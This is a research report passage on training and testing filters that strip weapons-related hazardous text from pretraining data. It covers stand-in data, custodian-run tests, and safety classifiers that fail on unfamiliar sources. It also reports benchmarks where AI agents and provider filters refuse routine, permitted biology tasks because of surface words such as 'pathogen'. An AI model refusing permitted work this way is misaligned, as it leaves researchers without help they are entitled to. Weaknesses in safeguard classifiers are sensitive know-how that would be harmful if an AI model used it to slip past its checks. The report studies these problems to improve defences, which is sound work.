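Researchers have tested conversation classifiers on unfamiliar data more often than they have tested filters for pretraining documents this way. The results are only indirect evidence about hazard filters, but they show how much a test can overstate a classifier's performance when the test examples come from the same sources as the training data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on language models' activations for about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured the classifiers' accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after leaving it out of training.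 A malicious prompt therefore scored below a harmless one in about 9% of random pairs instead of 0.4%. Across the four main models tested, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the source of a prompt in these sets was enough to label it, and another classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on sets that contained both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap. Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, which may use different scales, but this would not affect the accuracy figures.

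The builder of a hazard filter can test how well the filter handles unfamiliar sources without using any hazardous text. If the "remove" examples come from a journal collection, two language models and a set of redacted reports, the builder can leave each source out of training in turn and then test the filter on it. A large drop in accuracy is a clear warning that the filter may miss real hazardous text, but a small drop is only mildly reassuring, since real hazardous documents may differ from all the sources more than the sources differ from each other.

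Technical language can make a classifier much less accurate, although the effect varies. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts about finance, medicine and law. The table compares F1 on these prompts with average F1 on six public benchmarks.

| Classifier | Public benchmarks | Specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.367 | 0.005 |
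| ShieldGemma | 0.684 | 0.173 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.789 | 0.711 |
| WildGuard | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Aegis-Guard (stricter version) | 0.755 | 0.829 |
| ExpGuard | 0.857 | 0.933 |

Two classifiers almost stopped working, while others did as well as before or better. This is probably partly because the classifiers and the test define harm differently, which corresponds to the third term of Ben-David and colleagues' bound. For example, the specialist test counts unqualified professional advice as harmful, but a tool that looks for hate and violence isn't designed to flag it. ExpGuard has an advantage because it was trained on prompts produced by the same process as the test. When Choi and colleagues left those prompts out, its F1 fell to 0.853, about the same as WildGuard's.

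Public benchmarks can also overstate a filter's accuracy if it was trained on the same or similar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), classifiers scored between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points lower on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public sources. The classifier with the highest overall accuracy had the largest drop.

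### False alarms from alarming words

Unfamiliar data can also trigger false alarms, which in a corpus filter would remove useful science. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, reports that a moderation tool classified as violence a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, measured this problem in biology. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks, which experts had adapted from published research, and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software they tested refused 7% to 74% of attempts at the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of attempts at the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had started to reason. For instance, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the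 routine attempts, and the model declined another 4%.

Systems that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to surface wording, such as "pathogen". They chose tasks that would expose this weakness, so the refusal rates do not apply to ordinary use. They also note that some developers might reasonably choose to refuse some of the routine tasks.

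Disease names seem to be a common trigger. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a post by LatchBio, which helped create the benchmark, reports that five of six open classifiers flagged legitimate tasks about *Salmonella*, malaria and a virus that causes meningitis. Four of the six flagged a task about a diagnostic test for Ebola.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the subject using 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work, but the target protein is harmless in one, borderline in another and subject to strict controls in the third. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

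A high refusal rate did not reliably indicate how well a model distinguished between risk levels. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of safe ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so the drop must have come mostly from refusing more safe prompts.

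The design would also work for a corpus filter. A builder could take several kinds of harmless document, such as a patient leaflet, a news report and a school worksheet, and make versions of each that differ only in the disease they mention. If the filter keeps the leaflet on hay fever but removes the one on malaria, it is reacting to the disease's name. This test needs no hazardous text, so the builder can make it as large as necessary.

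### Testing through a custodian

Measuring a filter's recall on real hazardous documents requires running it on some of them. A government agency or laboratory that already holds such documents could do this for the builder on its own computers and return only totals.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Wintermute and colleagues keep their full set of 107 tasks under restricted access and have published only two of them. In the work on Anthropic's nuclear classifier, government experts checked the labels of synthetic prompts against knowledge that the company could not see. The published accounts of pretraining filters don't describe anyone running one on a restricted set of real documents. A suitable procedure might be:

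1. The builder finishes the filter and hands over all of it, including any word list and the threshold. The builder also hands over the stand-in test set.
2. The custodian's experts choose hazardous documents according to a written rule that the builder has agreed to. They must not use the filter, or a similar word list, to find them, because the filter would then be bound to catch them.
3. The custodian removes any document that the builder used in training, along with other versions of it.
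4. The experts record each document's format, language and source.
5. The custodian runs the filter on both sets, on a computer with no outside connection.
6. The builder receives the number of documents and the number missed in each group, but no titles, passages or individual scores. The custodian merges any group that is too small to hide a single document.

Running the stand-ins through the same test shows how well the filter transfers to real documents. If it catches 98% of the stand-ins and 80% of the real documents, recall measured on the stand-ins is about 18 points too high. The custodian could also train a classifier to tell stand-ins from real documents and report how often it succeeds, which would help the builder choose better stand-ins.

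The groups matter because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. In an invented example, a custodian tests a filter on 300 real documents about breeding queen bees.

| Group | Documents | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English scientific papers | 150 | 2 | 1% |
| English manuals | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| English forum posts | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Portuguese documents | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Total | 300 | 32 | 11% |

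The total depends on how many papers the custodian happened to have. If half of the relevant documents in the corpus are forum posts, a fifth are papers, a tenth are manuals and a fifth are in Portuguese, the filter will miss about 25% of them. The builder now knows to add forum posts and Portuguese text to the training set. The table would also show outsiders where the filter is weak, so the custodian and the builder should probably publish only part of it.

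The custodian also has to limit the number of tests. A builder who submits many slightly different filters can work out from the changing totals what some of the documents contain. Repeated testing also makes the results too favourable. A filter that misses 10% of hazardous documents has about a 4% chance of catching all of a random 30. If a builder submits 20 such filters and their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one catches all 30. The custodian can allow one test per finished filter, or keep a second set of documents for the final version.

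### How many real documents a test needs

If a filter misses a share *p* of hazardous documents, the chance that it misses none of *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any miss rate that would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. If the filter misses none, the highest miss rate not ruled out is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is about 10% for 30 documents and about 1% for 300. The table gives more exact figures, including some for tests where the filter misses a few documents.

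| Real documents tested | No misses | One miss | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

A filter that catches all 30 test documents could therefore still miss almost one hazardous document in ten. But a small test can expose a bad filter, because one that misses half of all hazardous documents would almost certainly miss several of the 30. A custodian could begin with a small set and enlarge it only if the filter does well.

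These limits apply to each group separately. If the custodian divides 300 documents into ten groups of 30 and the filter misses none, the overall miss rate is probably below 1%, but the rate for any one group could still be close to 10%. To establish a 1% limit for every group, the custodian would need 300 documents in each, or 3,000 in total. It is more practical to decide in advance which two or three groups matter most and collect more documents for those.

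The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent. The filter will probably catch all or miss all of ten versions of the same manual, so ten versions each of 30 manuals provide little more evidence than 30 documents would. The custodian should therefore count original sources, not files.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes a much larger sample, because even a low rate removes many harmless documents from a corpus. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a builder needs about 3,000 harmless documents with no false alarms. These documents can come from the corpus, so the custodian's experts can focus on the hazardous documents.

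A larger sample does not correct for an unrepresentative collection. An agency's archive may consist mostly of official reports, while the hazardous text in a web corpus may be mostly papers and forum posts. The limits in the table apply only to documents like those in the archive. In that case, results on the custodian's real documents could be a poor guide to how well the filter catches hazardous text in the corpus.

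## Evidence from fields that compared substitutes with the real thing

Few people can test a weapons-related filter on real documents, but researchers in three other fields have trained detectors on substitutes and then tested them on the real thing. Hateful posts are easy to collect, police forces hold seized images, and some dog trainers have access to explosives. The substitutes vary in how much of the target they contain. A model-written hateful post is still hateful, for example, but an imitation explosive can't explode. A useful question about each substitute is therefore whether it contained the feature that defines the target.

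### Model-written hate speech

Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *ToxiCraft*. They gave GPT-4 between 50 and 200 real harmful tweets, called seeds. GPT-4 identified their themes and wrote about 1,000 new tweets that varied in tone, irony, country and year. Hui and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise harmful tweets and tested it on real tweets they had held back. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless tweets, on four collections.

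| Training data | General hate speech | Election tweets | Hate and offence | Sexism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seeds and generated tweets | 0.624 | 0.406 | 0.152 | 0.532 |
| 100 seeds and generated tweets | 0.747 | 0.478 | 0.273 | 0.756 |
| 150 seeds and generated tweets | 0.855 | 0.580 | 0.441 | 0.860 |
| 200 seeds and generated tweets | 0.890 | 0.703 | 0.589 | 0.863 |
| All human-labelled tweets | 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.582 | 0.852 |

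With 200 seeds, the classifier did about as well as one trained on all the human-labelled tweets. This is less surprising for the election tweets, whose full training set probably had only about 246 harmful examples, so 200 seeds would be most of them. The other collections had about 840 each.

A program that called every tweet harmless would score about 0.44 on the third collection, so a score of 0.152 suggests a problem with the training or scoring as well as a lack of data. The table may therefore exaggerate how much each extra batch of seeds helped. The method of generation also mattered. When GPT-4 simply imitated examples from the same 200 seeds, the score on general hate speech was 0.632 instead of 0.890. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which also adds generated posts to real ones, likewise suggests that generated posts can be as useful as real labelled ones when real ones are scarce.

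The training set in *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains no real posts. GPT-4o read hateful posts from the forum 4chan and described the kind of person who might have written each one. Eight language models then wrote short monologues about 34 groups of people, in the voices of these characters and of others from a general collection. Four language models and two moderation tools voted on whether each monologue was hateful. The final training set has 67,452 examples, half of them hateful.

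The next table compares the F1 scores of DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on this set, with those of two other models. Cardiff-RoBERTa was trained on 13 existing hate-speech datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B is a much larger model that was only prompted.

| Classifier | Model-written test | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Average of the three human-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on generated posts | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.709 | 0.737 |
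| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.784 |

DeBERTa, which was trained on model-written posts, has an F1 15 points lower on human posts than on model-written ones. Llama's F1 is 11 points lower on human posts, even though it wasn't trained on the model-written ones. Most of DeBERTa's drop therefore probably comes from differences between the tests. Human posts may be harder to classify, and the datasets define hate differently. Cardiff-RoBERTa's lead over DeBERTa on human posts comes entirely from the Davidson tweets, some of which may have been in Cardiff-RoBERTa's training data. On the other two human-written tests, DeBERTa does about as well.

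Generated posts helped less when classifiers had already been trained on human-written ones. Further training on the generated set raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's average over all four tests by 0.5 points and that of LFTW-RoBERTa, a similar classifier, by 2.1. These gains came entirely from the model-written test. On the three human-written tests, Cardiff-RoBERTa's average fell from 0.771 to 0.763, and LFTW-RoBERTa's stayed at 0.738.

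Zhang and colleagues also relied on real hate speech in ways the builder of a weapons filter could not easily copy. The characters came from real posts, and the researchers chose how many of the six votes a text needed to count as hateful by trying different thresholds on 14,385 human-labelled posts from HateXplain, which was also one of the tests. They also removed offensive but non-hateful posts from the tests, so the classifiers were not tested on some of the hardest harmless examples.

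Using a variety of generators seems to have helped. With the training set held at 10,000 posts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised average F1 by 4.0 points according to the paper's table, or 7.0 according to its text. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on generated insults did up to 30% worse than those trained on human ones, because the generators kept using the same few insults. A narrow vocabulary may harm a classifier less than a rewriting model, since a classifier needs to recognise only one clue in a post that contains several.

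Synthetic labels can also make a classifier worse when the text is real. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a language model's labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels, and failed systematically on rare categories. Hazardous documents are also rare in a pretraining corpus.

These experiments are some evidence that a classifier trained on machine-written text will work on human writing, but they are weaker evidence about technical content. Hatred can be recognized in two or three sentences, language models are trained on a great deal of it, and an ordinary reader can check the generated text. Whether a breeding manual works depends on details that the generator may get wrong and that only an expert can check.

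### Lawful parts of an unlawful image

Researchers who develop classifiers for child sexual abuse imagery generally can't possess it, so they train on lawful tasks that cover part of the problem, such as estimating age, detecting adult content or recognising the type of room. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, call these proxy tasks. Proxy tasks differ from proxy domains, which replace the target with a different subject. The researchers send their code to the police, who run it on seized images and report the results.

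Coelho and colleagues trained a model to recognise rooms by comparing a new image with five labelled examples of each room type. It was right on 69% of public photographs. A Brazilian Federal Police agent then labelled 374 seized images by room type and ran the model on them. Its accuracy, averaged over the room types, was 43% when the examples were public photographs. An earlier room classifier by Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, had dropped from 72% to 37%. One likely reason, which police officers pointed out, is that public datasets tend to show bedrooms as they look in magazines.

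When the agent used five seized images of each type as the examples instead, accuracy rose to 63% without any retraining. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the seized images included only six of the eight room types, which probably left the model fewer wrong answers to choose from. The 63% also isn't averaged over types in the same way. Even so, about 30 real examples seem to have made up for much of the loss.

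Recognising a room is very different from recognising abuse. Coelho and colleagues also gave the model five examples each of abuse images and other images and asked it to tell the two apart. It was right 65% of the time on one police collection. On another, it chose among six categories, which the researchers then merged into two, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) was 53%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

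Combining detectors for more parts of a category helps, but the parts together may still not define the category. Investigators told earlier researchers that nudity alone does not make an image indecent, and that context, including the other files found with it, can be a better clue. A lawful image can therefore set off both an age detector and a nudity detector, and an unlawful one may set off neither. A text filter made of parts would have the same weakness. If it had one detector for bee larvae and another for step-by-step instructions, a recipe for fried larvae would set off both, while a breeder's diary that describes the whole method in passing would set off only the first.

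In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) combined seven existing models for six such tasks. None of the seven needed training on seized images, but the small program that weighs their outputs did. The police trained and tested that program on 2,138 images, 836 of them illegal.

| System | Trained on seized images? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system using age and adult-content detection | No | 64.6% | 68.6% |
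| Seven proxy-task models | Only the combining program | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| One general-purpose image model | Only the combining program | 85.5% | 83.3% |

The general-purpose model in the last row was not trained on any of the proxy tasks, yet it did nearly as well as the seven specialised models. So most of the improvement over the earlier system probably came from real labelled examples and better image models, and only a little from the choice of tasks.

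Ernesto and colleagues also tested all 127 combinations of the seven models. The best combination had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on the images they used to choose it, but 87.0% on images they had set aside. The nudity model alone came close to the best combination on the first set, at 90.5%, but the collection has only 286 images of lawful adult content, so a program that flags nudity will usually be right. A test set for a hazard filter with many manuals and very little harmless technical writing would likewise make a crude filter look more accurate than it is.

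The collection also can't show whether a system understands context, because its creators labelled an image illegal whenever it showed both a child aged 13 or under and nudity or sexual activity. A system that detected those two features perfectly would get a perfect score. The builder of a text filter should therefore have experts judge each test document as a whole, rather than define a document as hazardous because it contains certain elements.

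Police forces already hold labelled collections of the target material, which builders of text filters may lack. Even if a weapons agency has plenty of hazardous documents, somebody still has to write down what counts as hazardous and sort the documents.

### Dogs trained on imitation explosives

Real explosives are difficult to store and transport, so some trainers of detection dogs use imitations that smell similar but can't explode. The makers typically analyse the real material's vapour, then mix pure versions of its main compounds. *Fooling fido* (2014) tested imitations of TNT, the plastic explosive C-4 and a type of smokeless powder, with some dogs trained on the real explosives and others on the imitations. *A Review of the Types of Training Aids Used for Canine Detection* (Simon, Lazarowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dogs alerted to the version they hadn't been trained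 on only 0–25% of the time.

The imitations did give off compounds that chemists had found in the vapour of explosives, but a dog never smells the property that makes a material explosive. *Evaluation of the odor compounds sensed by explosive-detecting canines*, a Purdue University thesis, found that the vapour contains breakdown products, plasticisers and taggants (chemical markers) more often than the explosive itself. An imitation can contain several of these compounds and still smell wrong. Simon and colleagues explain that it may lack some compounds or have them in the wrong proportions, that it may smell too strong, and that the powder holding the chemicals may have its own odour.

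*Insights from the field* points out that the compounds laboratory instruments detect most easily are not necessarily the ones dogs notice most, so researchers can't use instruments to settle which compounds matter. *On the smell of Composition C-4* (2014) reports that researchers still disagreed about which compounds dogs recognise in C-4. By the same reasoning, a builder has to see how a filter scores synthetic manuals to establish that they are good stand-ins. Asking people whether the manuals look realistic, or comparing embeddings, isn't enough.

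Cocaine is the best-known exception. Two research groups found that dogs recognise it by methyl benzoate, a breakdown product, and not by the drug itself. An imitation that contains methyl benzoate but no cocaine can therefore work. Snapdragons and some perfumes also give off methyl benzoate, though, so a clue can be reliable without being unique to the target. Single compounds have worked less well for other materials. Dogs alerted to the single compound used for TNT 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the drug MDMA and 67% for C-4.

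Dogs trained on the real material can still fail if the samples are too uniform. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* describes dogs that trained on pure TNT and then failed to find TNT from other sources. Dogs trained to detect prostate cancer seem to have memorised the training samples, and did worse with new patients. Dogs trained only on pure ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of some homemade explosives, missed many mixtures that contained it, but improved when trainers added mixtures. In *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*, training on several chemically similar substances did not help. If filters behave similarly, which nobody has shown, adding more related subjects to the training data would be a poor replacement for varied examples of the target.

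Trainers can also let cotton or a polymer absorb vapour from the real material, then use it to train dogs. Simon and colleagues think these aids are promising but report few tests with dogs. The closest parallel in text is a real document with the dangerous details redacted. Removing the danger is easier with explosives, because a trace of vapour carries the odour but can't explode.

The alert rates are a poor forecast for text filters, because a dog may learn from a single imitation, while a filter can learn from tens of thousands of different documents and starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. But it would be useful to test in reverse, with a custodian of hazardous documents training a filter on some of them and running it on the builder's stand-ins. If the filter gave most of the stand-ins low scores, they would probably lack the features that distinguish the real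 documents, and the custodian could report this without showing the builder any of those documents.

### The feature that the detector uses

| Substitute | Did it contain the feature that defines the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated hateful posts | Yes | F1 of 0.737 on human posts, against 0.771 after training on existing datasets |
| Age and adult-content detection | Only parts of it | 64.6% recall on seized images |
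| Room recognition | No | 53% and 65% accuracy, against 50% for guessing |
| Imitation explosive odours | No, only some associated compounds | 0–25% of tests led to an alert |
| Methyl benzoate for cocaine | No, but it was the compound that dogs use | Dogs treat it as cocaine |

The substitute that contained the defining feature did well and most of the others did badly, though the measures differ too much for an exact ranking. *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (2025) reports a similar success. To detect certain wording in Italian job advertisements, the researchers took real sentences and swapped in job titles and adjectives with different grammatical endings. The detector had to find these endings, and a model trained on the altered sentences did better on real advertisements than the alternatives.

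Cocaine is an exception to the pattern, and it may be the most useful case for hazard filters. Stand-ins for weapons text lack the defining feature by design, but they can still work if they contain something else that the filter can learn and that nearly always accompanies that feature.

Most hazardous documents use the same vocabulary as adjacent papers, but so do thousands of harmless papers. A filter trained on vocabulary alone should therefore have good recall and poor precision. Synthetic manuals also have the form of working instructions, which fewer harmless documents share. A filter trained on them will probably do well if any detailed method for the task is dangerous, and badly if a dangerous method differs from a harmless one only in a few numbers. Redacted documents have the same problem with numbers, much as the taggers trained on invented patient names did badly at finding real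 ones.

A few real examples can supply information that the stand-ins lack. Hui and colleagues used 200 tweets, and Coelho and colleagues used about 30 images. If similar numbers are enough for text, a builder could train a filter mainly on stand-ins and have a custodian finish the training with a few dozen hazardous documents. The finished filter would then contain some information about those documents, so the custodian might not be able to release it.

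## Judging whether stand-ins reduce handling risk

A filter trained on stand-ins will probably miss more than one trained on real hazardous documents, so stand-ins are worth using only if they make the work safe enough to justify the loss. Li and colleagues chose approximate questions for WMDP because they thought building a dataset of sensitive information would itself help attackers. To see how far this reasoning applies to a filter, we can follow two imaginary projects from start to finish, one using real hazardous text and the other using adjacent papers and generated examples.

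### Two projects compared

| Stage | Real hazardous text | Stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Experts search for dangerous documents and read them. A leak exposes the documents and the search terms. | Staff download published papers. A leak exposes a reading list on a sensitive subject. |
| Generation | The project can skip this stage. | A helpful-only model writes examples, and a few people read some of them. A leak exposes the examples or the model. |
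| Labelling | Experts read each document and judge how dangerous it is. A leak exposes their judgments. | Labels come from a paper's subject, a prompt or another model. A leak exposes the rules. |
| Storage | A few administrators can open the documents. A thief gets a sorted collection of dangerous text. | More staff can open the data. A thief gets public papers and text of doubtful accuracy. |
| Sharing | Only vetted people see the data, and each copy could leak. | Outsiders can study the data, sometimes after applying for it. A leaked copy does limited damage. |
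| Filtering | The filter gathers real hazardous documents from the corpus. A leak exposes all of them. | The same |
| Review | Staff read samples of what the filter removed. A leak exposes the samples and their verdicts. | The same |

Stand-ins reduce handling risk most at the labelling stage. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 67,517 "remove" documents. If experts had labelled that many real hazardous documents at five minutes each, they would have spent about 5,600 hours reading dangerous text. A project using real examples might need far fewer documents, but every labeller would need the expertise to recognise the danger, and people with that expertise are also the best able to misuse what they read.

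The other large benefit of stand-in data is that it can be shared, so other researchers can find mistakes that could go unnoticed for years in a secret dataset. O'Brien and colleagues could find WMDP's guessable questions because the benchmark is public, and other groups have compared generated text with WMDP's papers.

### Restrictions on harmless data

People who build stand-in datasets often restrict access to them. Li and colleagues released WMDP's biology retain corpus publicly, but researchers have to apply for the forget corpus, although it consists of papers from a public database. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, handles the applications. It requires applicants to list their affiliations and everyone who may have access, and to agree not to share the data with anyone else without permission. It tells applicants to contact it if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, so the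 vetting is presumably light. The procedure creates a record of who has the corpus and discourages casual copying, but it would do little to stop someone willing to lie.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, are more cautious about sharing a set of questions. Their benchmark tests which biology requests language models refuse, and models should refuse 398 of its 542 prompts when they come from general users. The questions give no instructions, but the researchers share the data only on request, with organisations that have a track record in AI safety research. They also conceal the name of one theme, because most of the 52 models they tested answered every question in it. Publishing the name would show attackers where safeguards are weakest, even if each question were harmless.

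Proxy knowledge and public protein sequences also seem fairly harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues withheld what their filters removed, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* did the same. Both groups had reason to worry about retraining. The protein paper estimates that the computing power needed to undo the filtering in either study costs less than $100, provided the attacker has suitable data. At that price, the data is a large part of what an attacker lacks.

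It is less clear how much a leaked stand-in set would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP's biology papers as a fairly harmless proxy and think a genuinely hazardous dataset may be much harder to build. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how effective it is for retraining.

Restricting a collection of public documents mainly stops others from getting the selection without doing the work themselves. Restriction is most useful when selecting the documents took a lot of expert time, as it did for WMDP, and least useful when anyone could repeat the selection using a public label. A builder can therefore have reason to restrict a set even when every paper in it is harmless.

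### The pile of removed documents

In both projects, a working filter gathers real hazardous documents in one place once it runs, whatever data it was trained on. Stand-ins make that set of documents less dangerous only if they make the filter worse. The set can also be enormous, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist alone removed more than 30 million documents.

Somebody has to read samples of the real text being filtered to find out whether the filter works. Chen and colleagues did this, even though their labelled test documents were all synthetic. A project can therefore build its filter entirely from stand-ins and still have staff reading real hazardous text.

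How much a thief would have to read to find hazardous text in a stolen set of flagged documents depends on the filter's precision. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a classifier that scores web text for harm in general. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The mistakes included spam, source code and safety data sheets. A thief with those 975 documents would have to go through about 37 to find each severe one.

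Developers want high precision because a precise filter wrongly removes fewer useful scientific documents, but it also makes the flagged documents more dangerous to keep. If 80% of them were hazardous, a reviewer who read 1,000 would see 800 hazardous documents instead of 27, and a thief would hardly need to sort them.

The simplest protection is to delete the removed documents after the review, along with the filter's scores, which would show a thief which documents are worst. A list of the documents' web addresses would be almost as useful to a thief as the text. But some training methods need the removed documents. *DETER* trains a model against them and suggests that larger training runs could use more of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* keeps all the documents that its classifier scored as harmful, about 27.6 billion tokens, and trains on them with added annotations.

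Deleting the pile also achieves little if the developer publishes the filter, because anyone could run it on a public web collection and make a similar pile. O'Brien and colleagues released the code for their filter, which is easier to justify when the filter targets proxy knowledge than when it targets a real hazard. So a project's training data may be safe to publish even when its finished filter is not.

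### The generator and its output

Generated text brings risks that adjacent papers do not, and the first comes from the helpful-only model that writes it. Someone who stole the model could generate more text than the fixed set of examples contains. A company that already guards such a model for safety testing adds little risk by also using it to write examples, but a university group that made one for this purpose would have a new model to protect.

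A weaker generator would do less harm if it were leaked or stolen, but it contains less information about the subject and will probably produce worse examples. If a classifier relies on a model specialised in weapons text, as one of Chen and colleagues' classifiers did, that model is also sensitive, and the developer would have to guard it even after deleting the text.

The other risk comes from the examples. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used a helpful-only model to write conversations about cybersecurity and chemistry for teaching classifiers what to block. The design allowed for up to 60,000 conversations, half of them in the "block" category, where the model supplied the harmful content requested. A stronger model then graded the conversations on six criteria, including deception and legitimate intent, but not on whether the content was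 correct. A classifier may not need correct content, but without checking for it the builders cannot know how dangerous their dataset is.

Each generated example could be accurate, wrong or new. An accurate example is as dangerous as a real document with the same content, and perhaps more convenient, since a model can put on one page what is otherwise spread over twenty papers. A wrong example is usually much less dangerous, but the size of the error matters, because a reader with some expertise might correct a single bad step. Marshall and colleagues point out that a slightly incorrect answer differs from accurate guidance that someone could act on, and they acknowledge that their benchmark does not yet distinguish the two.

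A synthetic example could describe a working method that nobody has published. It could be more dangerous than anything in the web corpus, because most documents there are already public. Such examples are probably rare, but they become harder to rule out as generators become more capable.

Asking experts to sort the examples into these groups would create a new hazard, because a thief could go straight to the accurate ones. It is usually better to store all unchecked examples as if they were accurate, which takes little more effort than storing them carelessly.

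### Whether a realistic example has to be dangerous

If realistic examples are always dangerous, generating them saves very little. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. A filter recognises hazardous documents by features that they share with its training examples.
2. Only realistic examples share those features.
3. A realistic example of a hazardous document contains instructions that work.
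4. Working instructions need protection, whoever or whatever wrote them.

It follows that any synthetic example good enough to train on is dangerous enough to protect.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the fourth is plausible, though less so for instructions that are already widely available in libraries. But "realistic" changes meaning between the second premise and the third. A training example has to look right to a classifier, but it is dangerous only if it works for someone who follows it.

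This is the basis of the usual reply, that a filter needs a hazard's vocabulary and form but not correct instructions. A guide to breeding queen bees that gives the wrong age for the larvae would probably get nearly the same score as a correct one, but it would not produce good queens.

A hateful post does its harm through its wording, so a convincing imitation is harmful too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation tool still rated 184 of the rewrites harmful, and tests found no significant differences between these and the originals. This seems to support the argument that realism and harm go together, but a manual can be convincing without working, and it is harmful only if it works.

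For technical text, the best available evidence is an experiment by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues, in which masking the numbers in medical records clearly hurt only the task that involved dosages. By analogy, training examples with the wrong ages and quantities should be good enough for a filter that separates bee-breeding manuals from newspaper articles about bees. But if the filter has to separate a working manual from a useless one, someone has to supply the right age, because it may be the only difference between them.

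So the argument fails for broad filters but largely holds for very narrow ones. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a narrow filter preserves more of the useful science but may need dangerous training data.

The reply also works better for single examples than for whole datasets, because independent errors tend to cancel out in a large set. Suppose a model writes 1,000 breeding guides. 400 give the right age for the larvae, and the other 600 are divided evenly among ten wrong ages. Any one guide is more likely to be wrong than right, but a reader of the whole set would notice that one age appears 400 times and each of the others only 60.

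To keep stand-ins from revealing sensitive details, the builder can replace each detail with a randomly chosen value after generation, so that the correct value is no more common than the others. A filter that relies on vocabulary and form should lose little accuracy. An expert still has to decide which details are sensitive, and the builder should protect the list of those details.

### Weighing leaks against missed documents

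Handling risk is only part of what a developer should worry about, since a hazardous document that the filter misses can also do harm. In its simplest form:

expected harm = (chance of a leak × damage from a leak) + (hazardous documents missed × damage from each)

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 documents that would help someone breed queen bees, and each one the filter misses does 1 unit of damage. A builder can train the filter on stand-ins alone, add 300 real documents under tight security, or use a large set of real documents under ordinary security. The figures are invented.

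| Training data | Chance of a leak | Damage from a leak | Expected damage from leaks | Documents missed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins | 20% | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| Stand-ins and 300 real documents | 20% for the stand-ins, 1% for the real documents | 100 and 50,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 1,520 |
| Large real set | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 10,800 |

The small secured set is the safest choice here, even though leaking it would do 500 times as much damage as leaking the stand-ins. It prevents 1,000 misses and adds only 500 units of expected damage. The large set prevents a few more misses, but its weaker security adds far more expected damage than those few misses would cause.

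The break-even point is the chance of a leak at which the real documents do as much harm as they prevent:

break-even chance = (misses prevented × damage from each) ÷ damage from a leak

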